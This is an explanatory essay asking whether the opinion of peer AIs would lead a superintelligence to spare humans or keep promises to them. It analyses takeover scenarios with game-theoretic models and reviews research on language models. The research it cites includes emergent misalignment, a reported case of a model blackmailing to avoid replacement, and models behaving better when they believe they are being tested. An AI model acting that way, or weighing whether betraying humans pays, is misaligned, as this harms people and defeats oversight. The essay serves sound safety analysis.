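# Would Other AIs Care How a Superintelligence Treats Humans?

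## Why might other AIs matter to how a superintelligence treats humans?

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything, including planning and negotiation. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good called such a system an "ultraintelligent machine" and expected it to design still better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. Much of the later writing on the dangers of superintelligence concerns what it would want. Fewer writers have asked whether a superintelligence that cared nothing for humans would still have some outside reason to spare them or keep its promises to them. One possible reason is the opinion of other AIs.

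Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe a bargain in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A young AI is indifferent to humans but still weak enough for them to shut it down. Humans agree to let it grow, and in return it promises to spend a significant fraction of the universe's resources on a future they would consider wonderful. Both sides seem to gain, but humans have to do their part first. They give up the power to shut the AI down, which was also their only means of making it keep its promise.

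People sometimes keep promises to those who can no longer hurt them. Yudkowsky and Soares trace this to reputation. A reputation for honesty is useful among people who will deal with one another again, but its benefits lie far in the future, and natural selection has trouble producing genes that make people honest only when their long-term reputation is at stake. A general distaste for cheating was easier to evolve, and people feel it even when cheating would benefit them. Yudkowsky and Soares see little reason to expect AI training to produce the same distaste, and an AI without it would keep a promise only when doing so was to its advantage.

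The Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates the problem. Two prisoners serve two years each if both stay silent and three each if both inform. If only one informs, the informer serves one year and the other serves four. Informing is better for each prisoner whatever the other does, so in a single round, under the standard analysis, both inform, though both would prefer mutual silence. Repetition changes this, because a player can respond to a betrayal in the next round. But if the players know that the game has exactly ten rounds, nobody can respond to a betrayal in the tenth. Similarly, humans could not respond to a betrayal by a superintelligence that has outgrown their power.

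A superintelligence that humans cannot penalize might still be penalized by other agents. A *peer* is another agent, usually an AI, strong enough that its cooperation or hostility matters to the superintelligence. The *audience* is the set of peers, present or expected, who may learn how the superintelligence treated humans and act on it. An agent's *reputation* is what others expect of it because of what it has done before. If there is an audience, the risk of a penalty from it might deter even an AI that never promised humans anything.

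### Good's rule and Hanson's short people

The idea predates the current debate. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) credited Good with a "Meta-Golden Rule", which he paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge raised it while describing a future in which minds of roughly human level survive as minor components of much larger ones. He called the rule wonderful and paradoxical, and added that most of his friends did not believe it, "since the game-theoretic payoff is so hard to articulate". He attributed the rule to Good from memory. In a note, he wrote that he clearly recalled hearing of it in the 1960s but could not find the source, and he asked for help locating it.

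The wording of Good's rule is close to Seneca's. In the letter *On Master and Slave*, the Roman philosopher advised his readers to "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your betters", partly because their own fortunes could reverse. After the massacres in Marius's day, men of distinguished birth had ended up as shepherds and caretakers of cottages, so a master who despised slaves was despising a condition he might fall into himself. A superintelligence has less to fear from such a reversal. Good's rule gives it a selfish reason for kindness only if it expects to meet something at least as strong as itself, and if its treatment of the weak somehow affects how that party treats it. Vinge found this last link hard to state, but one way to supply it is an audience that sees how the superintelligence treats the weak.

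A year later, the economist Robin Hanson made a related argument in *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994). He imagined a world filling up with "uploads", software copies of human brains that can run faster than the originals and multiply at will. He asked what would stop uploads from refusing to repay their loans and seizing everyone else's capital. He compared them to short people, who could plausibly revolt tonight and kill all the tall people if they could coordinate. Short people don't do this, partly because some of their best friends are tall, and partly because they know that "all the blond people might go next week". In a footnote, Hanson extended the argument to AIs capable of wanting to revolt.

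Hanson explains the mechanism more clearly in a later blog post, *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*. He observes that organising a majority to prey on a minority is hard, but doing it once makes it easier to do again, so every member of the majority has more to fear afterwards. He used similar reasoning in *Prefer law to values* (2009) to make a general case for shared law between humans and robots.

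### Character and precedent

The blond people in Hanson's example are frightened because a majority has discovered how to get rid of a minority, not because anyone has concluded that short people are wicked. This worry differs from the one Good's rule suggests, though both are often called "reputation".

The *character argument* is the claim that if a superintelligence betrayed humans, other AIs would infer that it would betray them too. An essay titled *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* gives a full version of the argument, in which the observers may include alien civilisations and their AIs. If an AI destroyed the humans who made it, later observers might see it as a ruthless maximiser, or as an agent unable to plan for the long term. They could then treat it as a threat and exclude it from coalitions and resource-sharing agreements. The AI could guard against that by keeping humans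 alive, which would take few resources. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the same inference in *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?* and reject it. They think one AI would see another's theft from humans in much the same way as a man's neighbours see him taking eggs from a hen in his barn, which does not make them think he is a thief.

According to the *precedent argument*, peer AIs would resist the dispossession of humans because it makes their own dispossession more likely. Guive Assadi gives the current form of the argument in a post, *The case for AI property rights*, last edited in January 2026. He argues that if a coalition of AIs expropriates humans, each member has to wonder whether it is the next target. Katja Grace, in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, explains why this worry would be reasonable even among agents with no sympathy for the victims. After one successful looting, everyone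 expects more of the others to join the next one, which makes joining safer and a second looting easier to organise.

Two hypothetical cases show how the arguments about precedent and character differ. Suppose ten equally strong AIs agree to take everything humans own. The argument about character hardly applies, because all ten took part, so none looks less trustworthy than the rest and no uninvolved AI is left to shun them. The argument about precedent still applies, because each has seen a majority strip a minority of its property and go unpunished, and each could be in the minority next time. Now suppose one AI conquers the Earth by itself and, a million years later, meets an AI from another star. The two never shared a system of property that the conquest could have weakened, so only the argument about character applies. The stranger can still ask what sort of agent does this to its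 makers.

Different facts would therefore undermine the two arguments. The character argument is weakened most if AIs can inspect each other's code, weights or values to predict conduct directly, because they would then have little need to infer a peer's habits from its history. The precedent argument depends more on how well AIs coordinate. On Assadi's account, it holds while AIs still rely on past behaviour to predict one another, and fails if they can coordinate as smoothly as a single agent. It also fails under a singleton, a single decision-making agency that no rival can effectively challenge, because, as Grace puts it, an agent stronger than the rest of the world combined already has its majority. The character argument could still apply to such an agent if it expected to meet a peer some day.

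### What has to be true

For an audience to protect humans, five things have to hold together.

1. Peers exist, or the superintelligence expects them. Deterrence works through what the AI believes, so a peer that it merely thinks it might meet can restrain it, and a real peer that it has never considered cannot. This is why *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* can say that the aliens in its argument need not exist.

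2. Peers can learn what happened. An AI that killed humans might fabricate evidence that they were flourishing. Peers who foresaw the forgery might then ignore such evidence even when it was genuine, and honest treatment of humans would earn nothing.

3. Peers draw an unfavourable conclusion. They may decide instead that they are looking at a selective deal-keeper, an agent that keeps agreements only with those able to detect or punish a breach. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a used-car salesman who is honest with mechanics and cheats customers who look gullible. A mechanic who hears about the cheated customers has no particular reason to expect the same treatment. In the precedent argument the corresponding conclusion is "this could happen to us", and peers might fail to draw that one too.

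4. Peers act on the conclusion. Firms and governments deal all the time with parties they distrust, using deposits, inspections and small instalments. A peer might do the same with a known traitor if the trade was good enough.

5. Peers have no better source of information. If they can learn what they need from the superintelligence's code, or from its long record of dealings with other strong agents, then what it did to humans adds little.

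### When sparing humans pays

A superintelligence that cared only about its own resources would weigh these possibilities against what it would give up by sparing humans. Let *c* be the amount it would give up, as a fraction of all the resources it could otherwise command. Let *p* be the chance that it meets a peer that matters, and *L* the fraction of its resources that it loses if this peer refuses to cooperate. The peer might refuse for reasons unrelated to humans, so let *d* = *r*₁ − *r*₀ be the amount by which wronging humans raises the chance of refusal, where *r*₁ is the chance after the AI has wronged humans and *r*₀ is the chance after it has spared them.

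On average the AI keeps 1 − *c* − *p* × *r*₀ × *L* if it spares humans, and 1 − *p* × *r*₁ × *L* if it does not. The first amount is larger when

*c* < *p* × *d* × *L*.

In this formula, *p* covers the first of the five conditions and *d* combines the other four, which makes *d* easy to overestimate. Suppose a peer has a one-in-two chance of learning what happened, then a one-in-five chance of both thinking worse of the AI and having nothing better to go on, and then a one-in-ten chance of letting this decide the matter. Multiplying these chances gives a *d* of 1%.

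As an illustration, suppose *p* and *L* are also 1%. The product is one millionth of the AI's total resources, and whether that is a lot depends on what humans are asking for. Bare survival seems to require very little. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, estimates that keeping humans physically alive through an AI's industrial expansion would probably use up well under one billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Most of that loss would come from delay, probably of less than a month. A commenter on the forum post *But why would the AI kill us?* guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. If sparing humans meant losing one billionth, the incentive in this illustration would be a thousand times larger than it needs to be. Even if *p*, *d* and *L* were each only slightly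 above one in a thousand, the AI would still gain more than it lost by sparing humans.

If the young AI's bargain promised humans a tenth of the universe, keeping it would mean giving up a hundred thousand times more than the audience is worth to the AI in this example. Keeping the bargain would be worthwhile only if *p*, *d* and *L* each exceeded about 46%, assuming all three were equal. So an audience that gives the AI enough reason to keep humans alive could still be far too small an incentive to make it honour the bargain.

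The low figure for *c* also assumes that the AI already holds power. During a takeover, killing large numbers of people might improve the odds of success, and Redwood Research doubts that very small motives would restrain an AI then. If killing raised its chance of winning from 98% to 99%, restraint would mean giving up about 1% of everything, ten thousand times the illustrative millionth. An impatient AI would count a month's delay as a serious loss and care less about peers it might meet in the distant future. The figure could also be higher if several AIs were locked in an industrial race that they could not agree to slow. This is a problem for arguments that rely on an audience of other AIs, since that audience is most likely to exist in a world with several competing AIs.

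Reducing *c* also has some effect on *d*. An AI could keep humans alive in a shelter while it boiled the oceans, but its peers might not regard that as good treatment. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* similarly concedes that a kindness that takes very few resources may reveal little about the agent, much as a small donation reveals little about a billionaire.

*d* may also be zero or negative. It is zero if humans matter to peers about as much as honeybees matter in human diplomacy. It could be negative if peers prefer ruthless partners, or if they wronged their own makers and see restraint as weakness. An AI that does not know which kind of peer it will meet has to average *d* across all of them. Suppose half would be two percentage points more likely to refuse an AI that had wronged humans, and the other half two points less likely. The average *d* is then zero, and if the stakes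 are equal on both sides, the prospect of meeting peers gives humans no protection, however large *p* and *L* are. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* replies that killing humans is irreversible while sparing them is not, so an AI unsure which peers it will meet should wait. That gives humans some protection for as long as the AI remains unsure and loses little by waiting.

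## Would wronging humans make an AI look untrustworthy to other AIs?

The character argument relies on inferring how an AI would treat other AIs from how it treated humans. Yudkowsky and Soares's analogies of the hen and the used-car dealer are both objections to that inference.

### The hen and the mechanic

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs could violate human property rights but respect those of other AIs "without any tension or contradiction", just as a man can take eggs from his hen all his life and never touch his neighbours' property. Two AIs could agree on what belongs to each of them and promise to negotiate before touching each other's things, without also agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to humans, who could do little to defend it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to greatly prefer this arrangement to a "joint hallucination" in which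 slow and stupid primates control almost everything.

They cite human behavior as support. The law protects animals only as far as people value them, and nobody respected the dodo's property. Until fairly recently, people often failed to respect the property of humans from other cultures too. This last example is stronger than that of the hen because the victims could speak, own things and sign treaties. It suggests that a powerful group can leave others out of its rules even when those others could follow the rules. Whether other powers then trusted that group less is a separate historical question.

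The hen is a better analogy for theft than for a broken promise, because humans can make bargains and hens can't. A peer that learned the young AI had broken its promise to humans would know that it had accepted a deal, taken the benefit and refused to do its part. The peer would have reason to worry that the young AI would treat it the same way.

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a salesman who offers you a car for $8,000 and insists that it works. A working car is worth $10,000 to you, and a broken one is worth nothing. He knows whether the car works, but you can't tell. If he is honest with everyone, you should buy it, and if he cheats everyone, you should walk away. If he is honest only with mechanics, he would sell you a broken car. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans are in the same position with a young AI, because they can't examine it to work out how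 it will behave once it becomes a superintelligence.

An AI could coherently keep deals selectively like this. Yudkowsky and Soares mention PrudentBot, a program from their institute's research on Prisoner's Dilemmas in which the players can read each other's code. PrudentBot cooperates with programs that it can prove will cooperate with it, except for those that Yudkowsky and Soares call "suckers", which it defects against.

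Still, a mechanic who hears about the cheated customers learns that the dealer's honesty depends on whether the buyer can check. He might go on buying cars that he can inspect, but he would be foolish to pay in advance for ten years of repairs. Similarly, a peer might still trade resources with an AI that had betrayed humans, but refuse any deal in which it had to deliver first and could not force the other AI to do its part.

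Some peers might also draw the line between hens and trading partners differently. In a footnote to the same essay, Yudkowsky and Soares write that fair dealing applies between "things that can talk to each other", whether or not either side believes the other is conscious. So they object to users who promise ChatGPT money for better answers and never intend to pay. By that standard, humans belong with the mechanic, and breaking a promise to them still counts as breaking a promise. Yudkowsky and Soares are telling people how to behave, not predicting how a superintelligence would judge its peers. But their standard shows that a mind could reasonably care about who made a promise and whether they kept it, regardless of how clever the other party was.

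### How much trust would a betrayal cost?

The two analogies show that selective deal-keepers are possible. A simple model shows why it matters how common they are. Suppose a peer believes that every AI belongs to one of three types:

- An *unconditional deal-keeper* keeps its agreements with everyone, including humans.
- A selective deal-keeper keeps its agreements with capable peers and breaks them with humans.
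- A *betrayer* breaks its agreements with everyone.

The peer is capable, so both unconditional and selective deal-keepers will treat it fairly. The peer thinks a particular AI has a 0.2 chance of being an unconditional deal-keeper, a 0.6 chance of being a selective one, and a 0.2 chance of being a betrayer. The chance of fair treatment is therefore 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

Now the peer learns that this AI has betrayed humans. That rules out an unconditional deal-keeper, so the AI must be one of the other two types. Their original probabilities add up to 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, and dividing each by 0.8 gives a probability of 0.75 that the AI is a selective deal-keeper and 0.25 that it is a betrayer. The chance that it will deal fairly with the peer has fallen only from 0.80 to 0.75.

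A peer with different expectations would react much more strongly. If it initially assigns chances of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 to the same three types, it expects fair dealing with a chance of 0.70. After the betrayal, the remaining chances add up to 0.4, so the chance that the AI is a selective deal-keeper is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25.

| | Peer expects many selective deal-keepers | Peer expects few selective deal-keepers |
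|---|---|---|
| Unconditional deal-keeper | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Selective deal-keeper | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Betrayer | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Chance of fair dealing before the betrayal | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Chance of fair dealing after the betrayal | 0.75 | 0.25 |

In general, let *u*, *s* and *b* be the peer's initial chances for an unconditional deal-keeper, a selective deal-keeper and a betrayer. The chance of fair dealing starts at *u* + *s* and ends at *s* / (*s* + *b*), so it falls by

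*u* × *b* / (*s* + *b*).

The fraction *b* / (*s* + *b*) is the share of betrayers among all the AIs that would wrong humans. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with defenders of the character argument largely about the size of this share. If most AIs that wrong humans are selective deal-keepers, the share is small, and an AI that betrays humans loses little of other AIs' trust. If few are, other AIs have strong reason to distrust it.

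In the formula, *u* also caps the loss of trust. If the peer thought there was only a 1% chance that the AI would keep faith with the powerless, the betrayal could lower its trust by at most one percentage point. Yudkowsky and Soares expect honour of the human kind to be rare among AIs. A peer that agreed with them would find the betrayal unsurprising and lose little trust in the AI.

Now suppose the peer sees only a 50% chance of staying strong enough throughout the agreement for a selective deal-keeper to treat it fairly. With the first set of numbers, its chance of fair dealing is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.50 before the betrayal and 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 afterwards. That is a fall of 12.5 percentage points, compared with 5 for a peer sure of its strength. A betrayal of humans would therefore worry weaker peers most. Unfortunately for humans, weaker peers are usually also the ones whose refusal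 would harm a superintelligence least.

An AI deciding whether to betray or spare humans would compare how much other AIs would trust it after each choice. In this model, only an unconditional deal-keeper spares humans, so sparing them would raise the chance of fair dealing to 100%. That is 25 percentage points higher than after betrayal in the first case and 75 points higher in the second. However, a selective deal-keeper that knew other AIs were watching could also spare humans, and sparing them would then be much weaker evidence of fair dealing.

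### What people infer from conduct toward others

People judge strangers by how they treat third parties. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, recruited participants online to play two games. In the first, one player could share money with another, and a bystander could pay to punish a player who refused to share. In the second, a newcomer received some money and could send any part of it to the bystander. The experimenters tripled whatever the newcomer sent, and the bystander decided how much to give back. Sending money made sense only if the bystander seemed trustworthy, and the newcomer could judge that by what the bystander had done in the first game.

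Across 397 pairs, newcomers sent 16 percentage points more to bystanders who had punished selfishness than to those who had not. This extra trust was justified, because the punishers returned 8 points more. Sharing was a stronger signal than punishing. In another version of the experiment, with 409 pairs, the newcomer met a person who had decided whether to share in the first game. Newcomers sent 39 points more to those who had shared than to those who had not, and the sharers returned 25 points more.

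The newcomers had no stake in the first game but still treated it as evidence about their own prospects, which appears to support the character argument. But everyone in the experiment was an online participant playing for small sums, and the newcomer could just as easily have been the person who went without a share. No one was in the hen's position, so someone who keeps deals selectively would have had no obvious reason to treat some participants differently from others.

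Jordan and colleagues' explanation of their result also supports the character argument less than the result itself does. In their model, some people benefit from being trustworthy because of incentives such as repayment from those they help, or rewards from institutions. The same incentives make standing up for others less of a burden for them, so doing it is a sign that they are trustworthy. A superintelligence may have excellent reasons to be honest with peers that can repay or punish it, but none of those reasons would apply to humans who can do neither. Its treatment of humans would then reveal little about its treatment of peers.

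In a third version of the experiment, with 393 pairs, people could both share and punish. Punishing now earned only 4 points more trust, and punishers no longer returned significantly more than others. Sharing kept nearly all of its value. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* reports a later experiment in which people also favoured helpful third parties over punitive ones, and concludes that punishment is the more ambiguous signal. Observers apparently neglect a weak signal once they have a better one. If peers could see how an AI treated other AIs, they might likewise neglect its treatment of humans.

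### Does misconduct spread in AI systems?

An AI's betrayal of humans gives other AIs reason to distrust it only if AIs that wrong humans tend to wrong others as well. Some evidence on this comes from *language models*, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow set of examples) to write insecure computer code also misbehaved on tasks unrelated to code. They called this "emergent misalignment".

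Training on bad financial advice can have a similar effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an experiment in which Meta's Llama-3.3-70B was fine-tuned on risky financial data. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and its score on MASK, a test of honesty, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The model does not look like the used-car dealer, who is dishonest only with particular customers. If future AIs resembled this model, other AIs would have good reason to think that one kind of misconduct predicts others.

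The spread is far from complete, though. More than half of the model's answers were still not misaligned, and it lost only ten points of honesty. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as broad but uneven across test questions. They also found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict its scores on particular questions afterwards, so where misconduct turns up may depend on what the model was like before. They found considerable overlap between the internal changes that fine-tuning produced on the training examples and on the test questions, as would be expected if a single shift in the model was partly responsible for both.

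Emergent misalignment is weaker evidence about a superintelligence because, in these experiments, training on misconduct changed the model's character. The character argument concerns an AI whose character is already settled, and which reveals it by deciding that humans are not worth a share of the universe. An AI that has worked out when cheating benefits it need not have the general habit of misconduct that a model can pick up from bad examples. The tests also did not measure whether the models would break agreements with other AIs.

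### How language models use reputations

Other experiments show how language models respond when they can see one another's records. Most use a *donor game*. In each round, one agent can give something up to provide a larger benefit to another, who can't return the favor directly later. The giver benefits only if third parties notice and are generous to it in turn, a pattern researchers call *indirect reciprocity*.

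Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran an early version of this experiment with models that are now long out of date. Each group had 12 copies of the same model, and a recipient got twice what the donor gave up. Before deciding, the donor saw how much the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, how much the agent that received that gift had given before then, and so on for up to three steps. After 12 rounds the richer half survived, and new agents designed their strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous in three runs out of five. GPT-4o agents became less generous, and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents improved only slightly. When Vallinder and Hughes cut the record to a single step, cooperation grew less among the Claude agents and stopped growing among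 the Gemini agents. Some models could evidently use information about how a stranger had treated others, but having that information did not guarantee cooperation.

More recent models have done better. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in a donor game with no fixed end, where the recipient could message the whole group about how the donor had behaved. Without these messages, the models donated in at most 36% of rounds, and most never donated at all. With the messages, they donated in 60% to 100% of rounds, depending on the model. When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that never donated, the others gradually stopped helping it. In most cases the groups also withstood two cheats who praised each other and lied about everyone else.

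Zhu and colleagues told every agent to pursue its own long-term interest. The *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, donated when a good reputation would earn back what they gave. They never donated when nobody could spread the news, and they mostly refused when the game had a known last round, even with the messages. A group of such selective deal-keepers can discipline its own members, but an agent that knows what the others are like has no reason to be surprised when one of them mistreats somebody who can't affect its reputation. In this game, moreover, the victim reports the mistreatment, which humans could not do if the AI had killed them.

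It also matters what the audience thinks of the victim. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to judge people who had helped or refused to help somebody else. In each of 43,200 prompts, the researchers told the model what it already thought of the person who needed help. If that person had a good reputation, every model but one generally called helping good and refusing bad. If the reputation was bad, some models still condemned a refusal, others excused it, and Llama 3.3 70B tended to disapprove of those who helped. Within most families of models, the newer and larger ones gave more weight to the reputation of the person in need.

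In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge players who could pay into a common pool with two others. By default, both models approved of players who paid in and disapproved of those who did not, almost regardless of the other players' reputations. After the researchers explained how reputations can protect a group from freeloaders, the models became more willing to excuse players who withheld money from partners with a bad reputation. If other AIs judged by the default rule, humans would be fairly safe, because refusing to help would count as bad whoever the victim was. Under the rule the models moved toward after the explanation, humans would be protected only if those AIs thought well of them.

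Wei and colleagues also worked out mathematically which rules sustain cooperation in groups of three. Under the most robust rules, players contribute when everyone else in the group has a good reputation and withhold as soon as one member has a bad one. A single bad mark could therefore lose an AI the cooperation of whole groups. But the rule doesn't specify what earns a bad reputation. In these models each player can both contribute and benefit, so anyone who wrongs a player has wronged a possible partner of everyone else. Humans might have nothing to contribute that a group of superintelligences wanted, in which case the group could enforce strict standards among its members and still have no reason to judge them by how they treat humans.

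Other AIs might also copy the betrayer instead of shunning it. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) found that one AI agent's admission of cheating could lead other agents to cheat more and to adopt its excuse, while one honest agent could have the opposite effect. The agents read only one scripted message about one kind of rule, and it made no difference to agents that had already made up their minds. Still, if a superintelligence robbed humans and got away with it, other AIs might learn that they could safely do the same.

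### Do AIs treat humans and AIs differently?

The hen analogy depends on AIs sorting the world into beings like themselves and beings like us. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues tested language models for a similar preference. They gave each model two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a human and one by an AI, and asked which item it would recommend. When GPT-4 had written the AI's version, the models picked it 89% of the time for products, 78% for papers and 70% for films. Human judges picked it 36%, 61% and 58% of the time, so the difference probably does not come from quality alone, although there were only 13 judges. Preferring a certain style of writing is very different from drawing a moral boundary, however, and the experiment involved no betrayal and did not test whether the models trusted AIs more than humans.

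Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, tested group loyalty more directly. They divided 64 AI agents into two groups, and each agent chose one of 13 ways to split points between two others, where more for one always meant less for the other. The groups were arbitrary, but agents favoured members of their own. When told that the other group was entirely human, the agents stopped showing this favouritism, though it could return when they were unsure whether they were dealing with humans. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents had absorbed a habit of taking sides from human writing, along with a separate norm of fairness toward humans that applies only when they recognise that they are dealing with a human.

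This result doesn't fully support either side. The agents divided others into "us" and "them" on trivial grounds, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, but they did not treat humans as the out-group. However, developers train current models to treat people well, and a superintelligence trained differently might show the same group loyalty without treating humans fairly.

AIs may also hold humans and machines to different standards. In *Human aversion?* (2025), an AI agent received predictions from human and machine advisers and decided how much weight to give them. It gave less weight to humans who had made errors, but gave less weight to machines only when their errors were extreme. When the researchers asked how much it trusted each adviser, its answers showed no such difference. If AIs were similarly lenient toward one another, they might forgive an AI for conduct that they would hold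 against a human. They might also say they condemned an AI for betraying humans, yet keep trading with it. But these advisers had only made mistakes, and an AI might judge deliberate cheating differently.

No published experiment appears to compare how much an AI distrusts a partner that cheated a human with how much it distrusts one that cheated another AI. A simple test would have a model play the trust game that Jordan and colleagues used, with partners whose records showed a broken promise to a human, a broken promise to an AI, or no broken promises. If the model assumed that most cheats keep their deals with some kinds of partner but not others, it would send nearly as much money to a partner that had cheated a human as to one with a clean record, and much less to one that had cheated an AI. Researchers could also vary whether the victim had been able to retaliate, to test whether the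 model's trust depended on what the victim was or only on how strong it was.

The closest existing work is probably *Social Priors* (2026), which used a similar trust game. A model had $10 and could send any part of it to a partner, who received three times that amount and could return some of it. The partner was described as a person, an AI agent or a user of an AI assistant. The study compared models trained to view AI users favourably with models trained to view them unfavourably. After the partner had reciprocated in ten exchanges, the models with the unfavourable view sent $7.30 to an ordinary person but only $3.70 to an AI user, while the other models sent about $8.60 to each. Ten rounds of good behaviour were therefore not enough to overcome a bad opinion of AI users as a group. However, all of these partners had built their records with the model itself, so the game does not show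 how the model would have judged their conduct toward somebody else.

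## Does good treatment prove anything when the AI knows it is being watched?

Kindness to people who can never repay it seems revealing because the kind person has nothing to gain. But if other AIs are watching and reward an AI for treating humans well, even an AI that cares only about its own resources has a reason to do so, and those watching who know this will be less impressed.

People discount good deeds in a similar way. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, note that people tend to admire anonymous donations most, although these typically make up less than 1% of the total. In their model, a reward for a good deed makes observers doubt the motive, and publicity can do the same. They cite an experiment in which 52% of women were willing to become blood donors without pay, but only 30% when the programme paid about $7. When the women could pass the money on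 to a cancer charity, the figure rose to 53%. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that payment had made giving blood weaker evidence of the donor's character. A selfish superintelligence would not be put off by a reward, but the reward would make its good conduct just as hard to interpret.

### When conduct reveals character

The standard analysis of this problem comes from the economist Michael Spence's model of hiring in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can't see applicants' ability, but they can see their schooling. In the simplest version, schooling makes nobody more productive, but able people find it easier.

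The economist David Autor illustrates the model with simple numbers in *Lecture Note 20 — Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*. An able worker produces 2 and a less able worker produces 1. A unit of schooling costs the able worker 0.5 and the less able worker 1. Employers pay 2 to anyone with enough schooling and 1 to everyone else, so qualifying raises a worker's pay by 1. If employers require 1.5 units, qualifying costs an able worker 0.75 and a less able one 1.5, so only the able workers go to school, and employers are right to pay them more.

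Spence (1981), in *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, writes the general condition as a pair of inequalities. To apply it here, suppose there are two types of AI. A trustworthy AI keeps its agreements with peers, and a ruthless AI breaks them whenever that pays. Neither cares about humans for their own sake. Let *V* be the value of peers' trust, as a fraction of an AI's resources, and let *c*ₜ and *c*ᵣ be what the trustworthy and the ruthless AI give up by sparing humans. Sparing humans separates the two types only if

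*c*ₜ < *V* < *c*ᵣ.

If *V* is smaller than both costs, neither type spares humans to earn trust. If it is larger than both, both types do.

### Why a ruthless AI would spare humans too

Suppose that sparing humans takes one billionth of either type's resources and that full trust is worth one thousandth of them, after allowing for the chance that the AI never meets a peer. Trust is then worth a million times as much as the resources used to spare humans. A ruthless AI would spare humans to gain that trust unless doing so took more than one thousandth of its resources. Raising the amount equally for both types wouldn't help tell them apart, because *V*, the value of trust, would have to be both above and below the same number.

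So trustworthy and untrustworthy AIs both spare humans, and peers cannot tell them apart by this behaviour. This is called *pooling*. If peers initially thought that half of all AIs were trustworthy, they still think so after seeing an AI spare humans.

This is enough to protect humans, though. Suppose the benefit an AI gets from peers is proportional to the chance they give it of being trustworthy. An AI that spares humans gets half of one thousandth, or 1/2,000. An AI that wrongs humans gets nothing if peers assume that any AI that does so is ruthless. It would lose 1/2,000 of its resources to save one billionth, which is 500,000 times less. Peers can therefore protect humans by penalising mistreatment, even if good treatment isn't evidence that an AI is trustworthy.

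Humans ruled by a ruthless AI would be worse off if good treatment showed which AIs were trustworthy. Suppose the same generosity were half as large a loss to a trustworthy AI as to a ruthless one, and peers trusted only AIs that gave humans enough to make that loss 0.0006 of a trustworthy AI's resources and 0.0012 of a ruthless one's. Since trust is worth 0.001, the trustworthy AI would give that much and the ruthless one would not. Peers could then tell them apart, but a ruthless AI would have no hope of earning their trust and so no reason to spare anyone.

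In the hiring model, this kind of pooling is pure waste, because everyone pays for schooling from which employers learn nothing. Autor ranks this outcome below one in which nobody goes to school. In the case of humans and AIs, the AIs' "wasted" resources keep humans alive.

People also conform when enough is at stake. *A Theory of Conformity* (Bernheim, 1994) models individuals with different tastes who care what others think of them. Many of them follow one rigid standard if status matters enough compared with their own preferences, but no standard emerges if it matters little. Likewise, trust worth one thousandth of an AI's resources would not be enough to make either type keep a promise to give away a tenth of the universe.

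### Do current models behave better when they think they are being tested?

Some language models seem to behave better when they think they are being tested. In 2025, Anthropic placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional scenario where it could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. The model resorted to blackmail much more often when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. This alone doesn't show that the belief caused the difference, since whatever led the model to one belief or the other might also have affected its behaviour. But in the same year, OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research found causal evidence that awareness of being tested makes models less likely to act covertly.

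Models also seem to represent the difference between tests and ordinary use internally. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each of six models. Given one prompt from a test and one from ordinary use, the classifier identified the test prompt more than 70% of the time at the best layer of each model, compared with 50% for guessing. This result does not show whether the difference affects the models' behavior.

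A peer that had only seen an AI behave well under observation should therefore be cautious about how that AI would behave unobserved. The findings are more encouraging for humans, because they suggest an AI can behave better when it thinks someone is watching, even if its character stays the same. But these models were reacting to possible tests by humans, and the experiments don't show that they would care what other AIs think of them.

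### Peers might not care

The same numbers also allow a much worse outcome. Suppose peers ignore how an AI treats humans. An AI that spares humans then gives up a billionth and gains nothing, so neither type spares them. Since every AI wrongs humans, peers learn nothing from seeing one do it, and they still think each AI has a one-in-two chance of being trustworthy.

Both outcomes are *equilibria*, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour.

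| | Peers penalise mistreatment | Peers ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| What both types of AI do | Spare humans | Wrong humans |
| Chance that an AI is trustworthy, after peers see its conduct | 50% | 50% |
| What an AI ends up with from its choice | 1/2,000 minus one billionth | 1/2,000 |
| What nobody does | Wrong humans | Spare humans |
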